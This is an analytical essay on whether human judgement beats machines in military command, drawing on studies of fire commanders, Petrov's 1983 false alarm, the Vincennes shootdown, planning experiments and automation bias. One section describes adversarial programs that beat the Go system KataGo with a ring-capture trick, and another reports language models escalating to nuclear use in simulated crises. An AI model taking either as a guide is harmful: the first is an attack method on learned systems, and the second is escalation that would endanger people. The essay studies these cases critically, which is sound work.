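Judgement is partly a skill and partly a matter of authority. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay base their case for human command on the difference between prediction and judgement. Estimating casualties is prediction, and software may come to do it better than a staff. Deciding whether fifty casualties are acceptable takes judgement, because the answer depends on what the state is fighting for. A language model can answer that question too, perhaps sensibly, but its answer has no standing until someone with authority adopts it. Responsibility depends wholly on authority, so a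 program does not become the commander by predicting battles better than a general, just as a staff officer would not.

### Coup d'œil and the fire commanders

The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz gave the classic account of a commander's intuition in *On War*, published posthumously in 1832. He called it coup d'œil, French for "glance". Soldiers had used the phrase for judging ground and distance by eye, and Clausewitz extended it to the mind's quick grasp of a truth that most people would miss or reach only after long thought. He paired it with determination, the courage to act on that insight despite doubt.

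Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) offered a possible mechanism in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, where they identified coup d'œil with the skill they had found in fire commanders. The US Army funded the study to learn how experts decide when they have seconds and lives depend on them. The researchers interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They reconstructed the timeline of each incident and looked for every point where the commander could have acted differently.

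They found 156 decision points. In 127 of them, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what it called for. He compared options in only 18, and in 11 he had to devise a new course of action. The officers estimated that they had made 116 of 134 decisions in under a minute, not counting those at an enormous fire at an oil pumping station.

Klein and his colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or a spongy roof underfoot, and matches them to a type of situation he has learned to recognise from many earlier ones. Each type comes with a goal, expectations about what will happen next and a usual first action. If he has time, he imagines carrying out that action. If he thinks it will work, he orders it. If it nearly works, he alters it, and otherwise he moves on to the next action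 that comes to mind. Because he considers one option at a time, he nearly always has something ready to do.

One commander found a semi-conscious woman dangling from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. He first considered the standard rescue harness, but he pictured his crew turning her over to fasten it from the front and realised this would endanger all of them. He rejected a second kind of strap for similar reasons. Then he remembered the belt that clips firefighters to their ladders, which fastens from behind. He had reached his decision in less than a minute. But the belt was sized for a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised afterwards that a plain rope would have worked better. Commanders who use this method find a workable option quickly, but they may never think of the best one.

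The expectations also help officers notice when something is wrong. Another officer led his men into a burning house and hosed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. Without knowing why, he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water no longer fitted together in the usual way.

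The study shows how experienced commanders decide, but it did not examine whether their decisions were correct. It relied on the officers' memories of incidents chosen for being unusual, and the researchers often had to suggest the alternatives themselves. The pumping station fire also shows the limits of the commanders' skill. Nobody there had fought anything like it, the commanders deliberated in groups and brought in consultants, and the fire burned for a week before they contained it.

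### When a hunch deserves trust

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain. He and Gary Klein later spent several years trying to pin down their disagreement about intuition and found that they disagreed less than they expected.

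In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for its cues to help predict what will happen, and the person must have practised in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Their examples include warfare and poker, where good play wins more often over many hands. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is skilled, since an unfounded hunch feels the same. Skill also varies between related jobs. An earlier review they cite found real expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts.

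Military tasks vary widely in how well they meet these conditions. Drilled air-defence tasks meet them best, because missiles and aircraft obey physics and a simulator can take a crew through twenty engagements in a day, showing them each result immediately. The crew's quick reactions deserve trust as long as the real engagement resembles the drill. Software is also likely to do well here, because it outperforms people in highly predictable work, mainly by avoiding lapses of attention. The danger comes from situations the drill did not cover. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the US Navy's most advanced cruisers, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, and the Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress.

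After sixty patrols in the same valley, a platoon leader may notice that the market is empty on market day. This is a good cue, and he often learns within the hour whether he read it correctly. But if he turns back from an ambush that did not exist, he never finds out that he was wrong. If he searches only young men who look nervous, every weapon he finds will be on a nervous young man, and he will trust the sign more whether or not it is reliable. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where people learn false lessons from experience "wicked". His example is a doctor who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues and, because he didn't wash his hands, gave them the disease. Some of the platoon leader's skill may also be useless in a new valley or against a new enemy.

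A theatre commander in his first war with an equal power has much less to go on. Some of his work is predictable, such as how long a division takes to move by road, but he has never seen how this enemy reacts to losing a fleet. He gets one campaign, and by the time he can tell whether his opening moves were sound, much else has changed. Kahneman and Klein consider long-range political forecasting close to impossible, and experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years did no better at it than newspaper readers. A commander's sense of how such a war will end is more like those forecasts than like a fire officer's sense of a burning house. He would do better to test his hunches with his staff, for instance through Klein's "premortem", in which everyone imagines that the plan has failed and spends two minutes writing down why.

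An officer on nuclear warning duty has never seen a real attack, and neither has anyone who trained him. His practice consists of drills and false alarms, so he can become expert in how the warning system behaves but not in what an attack looks like. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a false alarm on 9 November 1979, when American missile crews received warning of a massive Soviet strike and strapped themselves in to launch.

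### What Stanislav Petrov did

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the Soviet centre that checked warnings from a new network of satellites. A siren sounded, and a screen displayed a warning that the United States had launched a missile. Warnings of four more followed. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He could be sure of the malfunction only 23 minutes later, when no missile had landed.

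The satellite had probably mistaken sunlight for missile exhaust. According to Forden and colleagues, the satellite was almost exactly in line with the sun and an American missile base in Montana, and high clouds over the base reflected the light.

Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that the alerts went to the General Staff automatically and that Petrov's task was to judge whether they were genuine, though popular accounts often say he kept the alarm from his superiors. Whether he prevented a war is also uncertain. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar to confirm the attack before retaliating.

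Petrov gave different explanations of his decision. The National Security Archive quotes him telling the Washington Post about "a funny feeling in my gut". In WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), he credits gut feeling over logic and recalls telling himself that he would not be the cause of a third world war. But in 2015 he told the Associated Press that he had no time for such thoughts and simply had to decide how reliable the computer was.

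He also gave specific reasons, some better than others. He had been briefed that an American attack would be massive, so five missiles made no sense to him. This was a reasonable inference about American plans, but it would not have exposed the false alarm of 1979, which showed a massive strike. Ground radar had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence. The radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so the radars would also have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack. Finally, he distrusted the system, with good reason. He worked on its software and knew that it had entered service before it was ready. The alert had also passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks so cleanly that he became suspicious.

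He relied mostly on reasoning from context and on an engineer's distrust of a new machine whose workings he knew, and probably less on intuition. He could not have recognised a real attack, but he could recognise odd behaviour in his own system, and Kahneman and Klein consider noticing anomalies a mark of true expertise.

None of it made him sure. He put the odds at 50/50, and odds alone can't settle such a choice. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, D the harm of dismissing a real attack and W the harm of confirming a false one. Calling it a false alarm is the better choice when

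p·D < (1 − p)·W

At p = 0.5 this reduces to D < W. If Petrov had dismissed a real attack, Soviet leaders would have lost some minutes of warning, since the radars would still have detected the missiles later. Confirming a false one might have started a nuclear war, though Dvorkin's account makes that less likely. Petrov may not have weighed the two harms consciously, but at even odds the right answer depended on which was greater. A computer can evaluate the inequality instantly, but someone with the authority to do so must first decide the values of D and W.

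Software could also have made Petrov's inference about the five missiles, if anyone had thought to write the rule. Soviet engineers rewrote the program afterwards, and the next year they apparently added a satellite that watched the same bases from a different angle. Petrov's contribution was to doubt the alert that night, on grounds the system's designers had not built into it. He told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers trained to obey orders and would have raised the alarm.

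### The War College challenge

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, call the belief in superior human intuition a dangerous assumption in *Meat Versus Machines*, published in the college's online journal, War Room, in September 2024. Of the three versions of this belief they examine, the first is the metaphysical claim that people have spiritual access to truth. They reject it as a basis for policy because no test could refute it. The second appeals to gut feelings shaped by evolution. They reply that these feelings are full of biases, and that a machine can do a job well without doing it the way a brain does.

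Hill and Gerras take expert intuition, the third version, most seriously. They accept Klein's findings but argue that war seldom offers the conditions for acquiring such intuition. Circumstances change, feedback arrives late or not at all, and officers who make bad decisions may die before they can learn from them, whereas a machine can survive its mistakes. They also cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who showed in 1954 that crude statistical formulas usually predicted patients' behaviour at least as well as clinicians did. A later review of 136 such comparisons, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, found that the formulas did better in 63, the experts did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

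In a War Room (2026) podcast, the pair stated their thesis that biology has no inherent advantages over technology. They do not claim that machines have already overtaken commanders, and they concede that expert intuition may prove to be a lasting human strength. They want the United States to develop AI that makes lethal decisions under uncertainty, and to rigorously test the supposed human advantage along the way.

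The best reply starts from the same psychology. Kahneman and Klein point out that a formula needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Clinics and loan offices can meet these requirements, but a first war with an equal power meets few of them, and the enemy changes conditions on purpose. The irregularity that undermines a theatre commander's intuition therefore undermines the machine too. Hill and Gerras answer that newer models can learn from very few examples, but no one has even a few examples of a war that has not happened. A simulator can produce millions of practice battles, but they all depend on its designers' assumptions about the enemy.

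This reply weakens the case for the machine but does not restore the case for intuition. Where cues are weak but real, formulas tend to beat people because they apply the cues consistently, while an expert who sees the same file twice may reach two different conclusions. Where there are no useful cues, formulas and people both fail. Kahneman and Klein insist that people must supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgement, because conditions may change, but they warn that supervisors grow passive, a tendency called automation bias.

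Hill and Gerras are right that recognition is a skill that should be tested rather than assumed. Their evidence does not bear on who should decide how many casualties a river crossing is worth, or who should be held responsible for them. To test recognition, an army could run an air-defence crew and its software through the same several hundred engagements, including some that neither had trained for, and compare their errors. It could not test a theatre commander this way, because there are too few wars to score him on.

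## The argument that human judgement is an advantage over machines

Hill and Gerras want proof before armed forces rely on a human advantage over machines. Other scholars think the nature of war already gives good reason to expect one. Their argument has four steps:

1. War is uncertain and hostile, and data about the next battle is scarce.
2. Systems that learn from data fail in such conditions.
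3. Experienced people fail less.
4. The side that keeps people central to command will therefore fight better.

Hardly anyone disputes that war is uncertain. Researchers have tested parts of the rest with board games, planning exercises, war games and forecasting contests.

### The authors and their reasoning

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay wrote the best-known version of this argument. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of good data and clear judgement. Both are often lacking in war, so they expect reliance on AI to make people more important.

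They worked out much of the reasoning in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. A drone films a vehicle (data). Software estimates an 85 percent chance that it is a missile launcher (prediction). An officer decides whether destroying it justifies the risk to the family next door (judgement), and a crew fires or holds its fire (action). When software makes predictions easier to produce, a headquarters will make many more of them, and somebody has to decide what each one is worth. The need for judgement grows with the supply of predictions, much as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

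Sometimes a commander can decide in advance. An order to shoot down anything that approaches the ship above a certain speed covers thousands of cases with one judgement, and a machine can apply it alone. Where every case is different, each prediction needs a fresh judgement, often from a junior officer on the spot. Goldfarb and Lindsay combine this distinction with the quality of the data:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
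|---|---|---|
| **Judgement easy to define in advance** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

They think sparse data and difficult judgement are the most likely conditions in military operations.

The table shows comparative advantage, which people can have in a task even if machines do it better. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. Similarly, people could be worse strategists than machines and still be the right choice for strategy, as long as good software was scarce. But software is easy to copy, and an army with a superior machine strategist would have little need to ration it. The argument therefore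 holds only if people are better at some part of command or hold an authority that no machine has.

Goldfarb and Lindsay would hand much of logistics to machines, but James Johnson, in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), considers it problematic to automate even routine operations in complex, fast-moving combat. The OODA loop is the American fighter pilot John Boyd's description of decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Many officers take it to mean that whoever completes the cycle faster wins. Johnson thinks this misses Boyd's emphasis on orientation, the mix of experience, culture and expectation through which people make sense of what they see. Machine-learning systems fill gaps in their information with patterns from past data, but those patterns change when an enemy reacts.

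He admits that people make far from perfect decisions in war, and claims only that their experience, emotions and luck give them "a sporting chance". Even this claim needs support, because if a war is too irregular for software to learn from, it may also be too irregular for people to develop intuition they can trust.

### Judgement as a target

Goldfarb and Lindsay describe human judgement as a strategic liability as well as a strength, because an enemy who knows a force depends on human judgement has a reason to attack it. If AI becomes good at one problem, a clever enemy will change the problem. An army whose software finds tanks in open country may soon face fighters who travel in buses and ambulances. Each strike then requires a moral decision, and a forged video of dead children could make officers hesitate and allies withdraw. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect more disinformation, subversion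 and moral controversy, and wars that last longer and end less decisively.

Keeping people central to command therefore helps only if a force has enough people with good judgement and can protect them from such pressure. The paper sets a demanding standard even for junior soldiers, who would have to see through the fog of war and reprogram their AI systems when something unforeseen happens. It asks whether China's army has the skill, flexibility and experience to use its AI well. Any other army that plans around human judgement has to answer the same question.

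### How people beat superhuman Go programs

Go provides unusually good evidence on how a learned system performs against a hostile opponent. Two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human champion. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it.

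The attacking program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's neural network about any position. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

The attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

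Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, then studied the attacker's games and learned its strategy. He was a strong amateur, though the paper calls him a Go expert. He used the strategy to win 14 of 15 online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

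KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers | 512 | 81% |
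| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Training worked well against attacks that KataGo had already been exposed to. The version trained on hand-made examples never lost to the original attacker. But new attackers beat both retrained versions, and needed only about a twentieth of the computing power that had gone into those versions. The one that beat the version trained on hand-made examples used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Having KataGo examine more positions per move sometimes helped. Against the version trained in nine rounds, the new attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, although another attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536.

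These results strongly support the claim that high average skill does not protect a learned system from an enemy looking for its weak points. They provide no direct evidence about how such systems cope with uncertainty or scarce data, because Go players see the whole board and a program can practise as much as its owners can afford. KataGo failed despite those advantages, so Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder in messier real-world tasks.

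The evidence for human superiority is complicated by the fact that a program discovered the attack. Enthusiasts and professionals had played with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Once people had seen the attack, they learned from it better than KataGo did. Pelrine learned to use it from game records, and a good player can easily explain the defence to a beginner. KataGo needed new training and still lost to variations that look only slightly different to a person.

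Human commanders can be deceived too. In 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main landing would come near Calais, and the deception kept working for weeks after the Normandy landings. But an enemy cannot practise millions of times against an unchanging copy of a general, as it might with a captured AI model. A trick that fools one drone will also probably fool every other drone running the same software, while generals differ from one another and may not all fall for the same trick.

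### Planning against the clock

The US Air Force has compared people with software in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The second, in 2025, dealt with choosing the best weapon for a target. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone. BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy* reports that two companies' tools produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy comparable to that of people. That is more than 300 solutions per problem between the two companies, far more than a commander can read, so most of the benefit depends on how well the software ranks them.

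In September 2025, Robert Claude, a Space Force general involved in the experiments, said that some machine-made plans would not have worked. He told Breaking Defense that the errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, and that a person would, for the foreseeable future, have to check the plans. Such errors are worse than absurd ones because it takes an expert to spot them. The companies had only two weeks to build their tools, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, and Claude expected later versions to make fewer mistakes.

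The machines did much better in the third experiment. People took about 19 minutes to draw up plans, 48 percent of which were workable. The best software reached 97 percent, and according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools could produce, in under a minute, plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes. Breaking Defense reported in January 2026 that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said his team saw no hallucinations (invented facts).

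These results count against the claim that experienced people fail less, at least in planning of this kind. The comparison somewhat favours the machines, because it sets the best software against typical human performance, and the figures come from the organisation promoting the programme. It would still be hard to attribute a gap of 49 percentage points to these problems alone. The lower human result also matters less if a commander needs only one good plan. If a team draws up three plans, each with an independent 48 percent chance of working, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one works, but the commander still has to recognise which.

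Staff can judge whether an aircraft has enough fuel or a sensor can see through cloud, so these plans are among the data-rich tasks on which Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people and machines to work together. The percentages also don't show what the software would recommend if an enemy had planted false reports in its data.

### The Vincennes

Experienced people can also misread a situation when their machines have given them correct information. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner climbing from Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft was transmitting a civilian identification code. Members of the crew nevertheless reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain fired about seven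 minutes after the airliner had taken off.

The Navy's inquiry attributed the mistake mainly to stress and expectation. Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, the crew interpreted later information to fit that belief. The system's design probably contributed. The displays showed altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare successive readings in the middle of a battle. A simple program could have compared two readings and shown that the aircraft was climbing.

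Stanislav Petrov distrusted a false alarm and the Vincennes crew misread accurate data, though both were trained and working under pressure with a machine's output. A navy cannot learn from famous cases like these how often people correct their machines and how often they make matters worse. To find out, it would have to count both kinds of intervention over many engagements, including uneventful ones.

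### War games and forecasts

Planning experiments cover tasks near the bottom of the chain of command. The best-known comparison of humans and machines on escalation decisions is *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues (2024). They had 214 national security experts, working in teams, play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had OpenAI's language models simulate teams playing the same crisis.

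The two groups agreed broadly on strategy but differed in many individual actions. The models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on which model was playing and on whether the researchers asked it to decide for the team directly or to write out the team's discussion first. The simulated discussions were shallow and unnaturally harmonious. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its decisions, although real players like that would probably act very differently.

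In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever gave in completely. No people played, so the study can't show that experts would have been more restrained under the same rules.

Results like these are a reason not to let a language model run a crisis, but they do not show that experts decide better. Nobody knows which moves in a fictional war are correct, so researchers can measure only how far a model departs from what experts do. If the experts share a mistaken belief about China, a model that reproduces it will score as more humanlike. Military Strategy Magazine separates two assumptions behind proposals for AI staffs: that language models are suited to operational and strategic planning, and that staffs made up only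 of them are acceptable for both the art and science of war. Even if a model passed a test of the first assumption, the second would remain open because it concerns what people should delegate.

Forecasting contests, unlike war games, have right answers. In ForecastBench, a public contest organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, people and language models estimate the probability of events that have not yet happened. Each forecast's score is the square of its error, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80 percent to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier contests, averaged about 0.081. The best model had already overtaken the general public but trailed the superforecasters, averaging about 0.101. That gap is roughly the difference between giving 72 percent and 68 percent to an event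 that happens.

The organisers then projected that models would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error, so the human lead may already have disappeared. That lead was never evidence about commanders, because superforecasters were chosen for their measured accuracy and armed forces promote officers for many other reasons. The questions also seldom involve an opponent who is trying to mislead the forecaster.

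### Different mistakes

Although the argument claims that people fail less than machines, they can also be useful if they fail on different cases. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the mathematics for checking software, and it carries over to checking targets. Let b be the chance that the machine makes an error in a given case, and t the chance that the checker misses it. If the two are independent within each case, the share of all cases in which an error gets through is

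P = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over all cases. The covariance, Cov(b, t), measures how far the machine and the checker struggle with the same cases.

If a recogniser is wrong on 10 percent of images and an officer misses 20 percent of its errors, errors will get through on 2 percent of images, provided that the two struggle with unrelated images. More errors get through if both do badly on the same images. For example, half the images might be clear and half blurred. The recogniser might be wrong on 2 percent of the clear images and 18 percent of the blurred ones, while the officer misses 5 percent of its errors on clear images and 35 percent on blurred ones. Averaged across the two halves, the rates are still 10 and 20 percent, but errors now get through on 3.2 percent of images.

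The officer makes the combination safer in both examples despite missing many errors. The Go results suggest that human and machine errors may overlap little on some attacks, since patterns that defeat KataGo look easy to a person. A second model trained on different data might also provide an independent check. Ghanem argues that buying it from another company does not guarantee independence, because both companies may have trained on the same public text. A person may also lose some independence by seeing the machine's answer first.

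### How quickly such claims age

In August 2016, DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, the first hacking tournament played entirely by machines. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against 14 of the best human teams in the annual contest at the DEF CON hacker conference and finished last. At the time, this was good evidence that hacking required human intuition.

Nine years later, the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 86 percent of the planted flaws, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to Ghanem. That contest barred people from taking part, so it did not pit machines against them again, but AI systems have since broken into real networks. The DASH results changed even faster, with only four months between the report of unworkable plans and the figure of 97 percent, although the two experiments set different tasks.

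Claims that machines are superior can also become outdated. In 2020, Goldfarb and Lindsay listed beating human champions at Go among AI's triumphs, but two years later Pelrine was beating the strongest public program by hand. The weakness remained after about 17 months of training aimed at fixing it. In these cases, machines' average performance improved quickly, while their resistance to a determined opponent improved much more slowly. An argument for human command based on machines' poor planning may therefore be out of date within a year. The argument that an enemy can find an input that makes machines fail has lasted longer, and test results cannot determine who should have the authority to accept casualties.

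### When the faster side wins

Even if people make better decisions, an enemy that skips human approval may act first. If approval takes a fraction f of the time from detection to action, removing it makes the process 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

A missile flying at 300 metres a second, detected 24 kilometres away, reaches a ship in 80 seconds. If an officer takes 20 seconds to approve the response, a quarter of the available time is gone and the missile is 6 kilometres closer when the ship starts firing. With faster missiles or several at once, there may be no time for approval. A drone that has lost its control link cannot wait for approval, and a network under attack may need to block an intruder within seconds. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that autonomy is valuable when communications fail and for speeding up command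 decisions. But it still wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force, on grounds of military effectiveness.

The time taken for approval matters much less in a planned strike on a depot. If staff take 40 minutes to find and identify the target, an officer takes 3 to approve the strike and the weapon takes 17 to arrive, removing approval cuts the total from 60 minutes to 57. However, approval's share of the total grows as software speeds up the other steps. If AI reduces the search from 40 minutes to 4, the same 3 minutes make up an eighth of the total, and the pressure to remove approval will increase.

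Armed forces have gained much of their speed so far without removing people from the decision. With Maven, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If the output was the same, each person handled a hundred times as much of it. More officers could approve targets in parallel, which would give each of them longer to think without reducing the number of strikes per day. This would not help a ship defending itself against a missile, because the ship needs one answer quickly.

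At higher levels of command, acting sooner often gains little. Choosing a campaign's aims takes days or weeks, and saving an hour rarely matters if the aims are wrong. In a nuclear alert, a few minutes' delay may use up some warning time, but a mistaken launch cannot be undone. Speed also has risks. Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in systems so complex and tightly connected that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Two automated forces that react to each other within seconds would form such a system.

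Johnson doubts that armed forces can contain the effects of automation by limiting it to tasks where seconds count and keeping people in charge of the rest. If an automatic defence system shoots down an airliner, its tactical decision causes a strategic crisis for the governments involved within minutes. Commanders can reduce this risk by deciding in advance where and when the system may fire, but they then have to foresee the circumstances in which it will fire.

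*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), offers a different reply to the speed objection. It argues that access to information limits wartime decisions more than processing power does. If jamming lets a headquarters hear from a battalion only once an hour, cutting the analysis from ten minutes to ten seconds still leaves it with information that may be an hour old. The report recommends using AI to support mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it. A company commander who can see a bridge, for example, does not have to wait for a distant model to work out whether it is still standing.

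Better links would not necessarily solve the problem. The Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* cites research on organisations to warn that more information improves decisions only up to a point and then makes them worse. Software that filters reports well could help with the excess, but it can't supply missing reports.

Under RAND's argument, the advantage lies with whoever is closest to the facts, which is sometimes a machine. At the bridge, the company commander may know about a local ceasefire or recognise the people crossing. But when a drone is over an enemy airfield and its control link is jammed, only the drone can see the target. The force must therefore decide before take-off what the drone may attack on its own. The person making that decision has time to think but cannot see what the drone will find.

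## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A person who approves each strike is a safeguard only if they notice when the machine is wrong. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 950 of them are correct. The reviewing officer catches 60 percent of the 50 mistakes, which removes 30. She also rejects 5 percent of the correct targets, about 48, so she adds more errors than she removes. If p is the machine's accuracy, c is the share of its mistakes that she catches and r is the share of its correct answers that she rejects, she improves overall accuracy only when

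(1 − p)·c > p·r

Striking a wrong target and sparing a correct one are rarely equally bad. If the first does twice as much harm, each mistake the officer catches counts double, and she is worth having. But it becomes harder for her to do more good than harm as the machine improves. At 99 percent accuracy, the machine makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 targets. Even an officer who catches all ten lowers overall accuracy if she rejects more than ten of the 990 correct targets.

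### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, lowers c. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students watch gauges in a simulated flight. Students with only the gauges responded correctly to 97 percent of the events. Others also had a warning aid that was usually right, and when it gave no warning, they responded to only 59 percent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were reliable.

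Even experienced people can miss a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false message that an engine was on fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, though the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator never displayed.

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, raises r. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched a forecasting formula make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a person. An officer whose software once marked a tractor as a tank may ignore its next ten warnings even if they are all correct.

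Mistakes are also harder to spot when they are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. If target review works similarly, a more accurate recogniser will make its human supervisor less watchful.

### Experiments on friend, foe and force

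Michael Horowitz, who presented the Pentagon's 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, saw a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested.

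In one experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If this pattern reflects how people learn, a one-hour introduction to AI could leave staff officers more prone to automation bias than no course at all. However, the experiment compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through training, and its participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong.

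To make the stakes feel real, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, first showed participants pictures of the destruction and suffering that drone strikes cause. Participants then watched a rapid series of images, each marked as an enemy or an ally. They saw one of the images again without its mark and had to remember whether it was an enemy or an ally, then decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. The researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong.

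When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases in a laboratory experiment and 67 percent in a larger online one. About 70 percent of their first answers were right, but only about half of their final ones were. The images appeared only briefly and people could not look at them again, so the result applies best to an officer who must rely on a fleeting impression, and less well to an analyst who has an hour to study a file of photographs.

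Wrong suggestions from a machine can mislead even professionals who have time to look. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays alongside what they believed was an AI system's grade. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggested grade was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

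The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, nearly all outside the military. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people choose between options, and a target review is that kind of task. Combinations tended to gain when the person alone was better than the machine and to lose when the machine was better.

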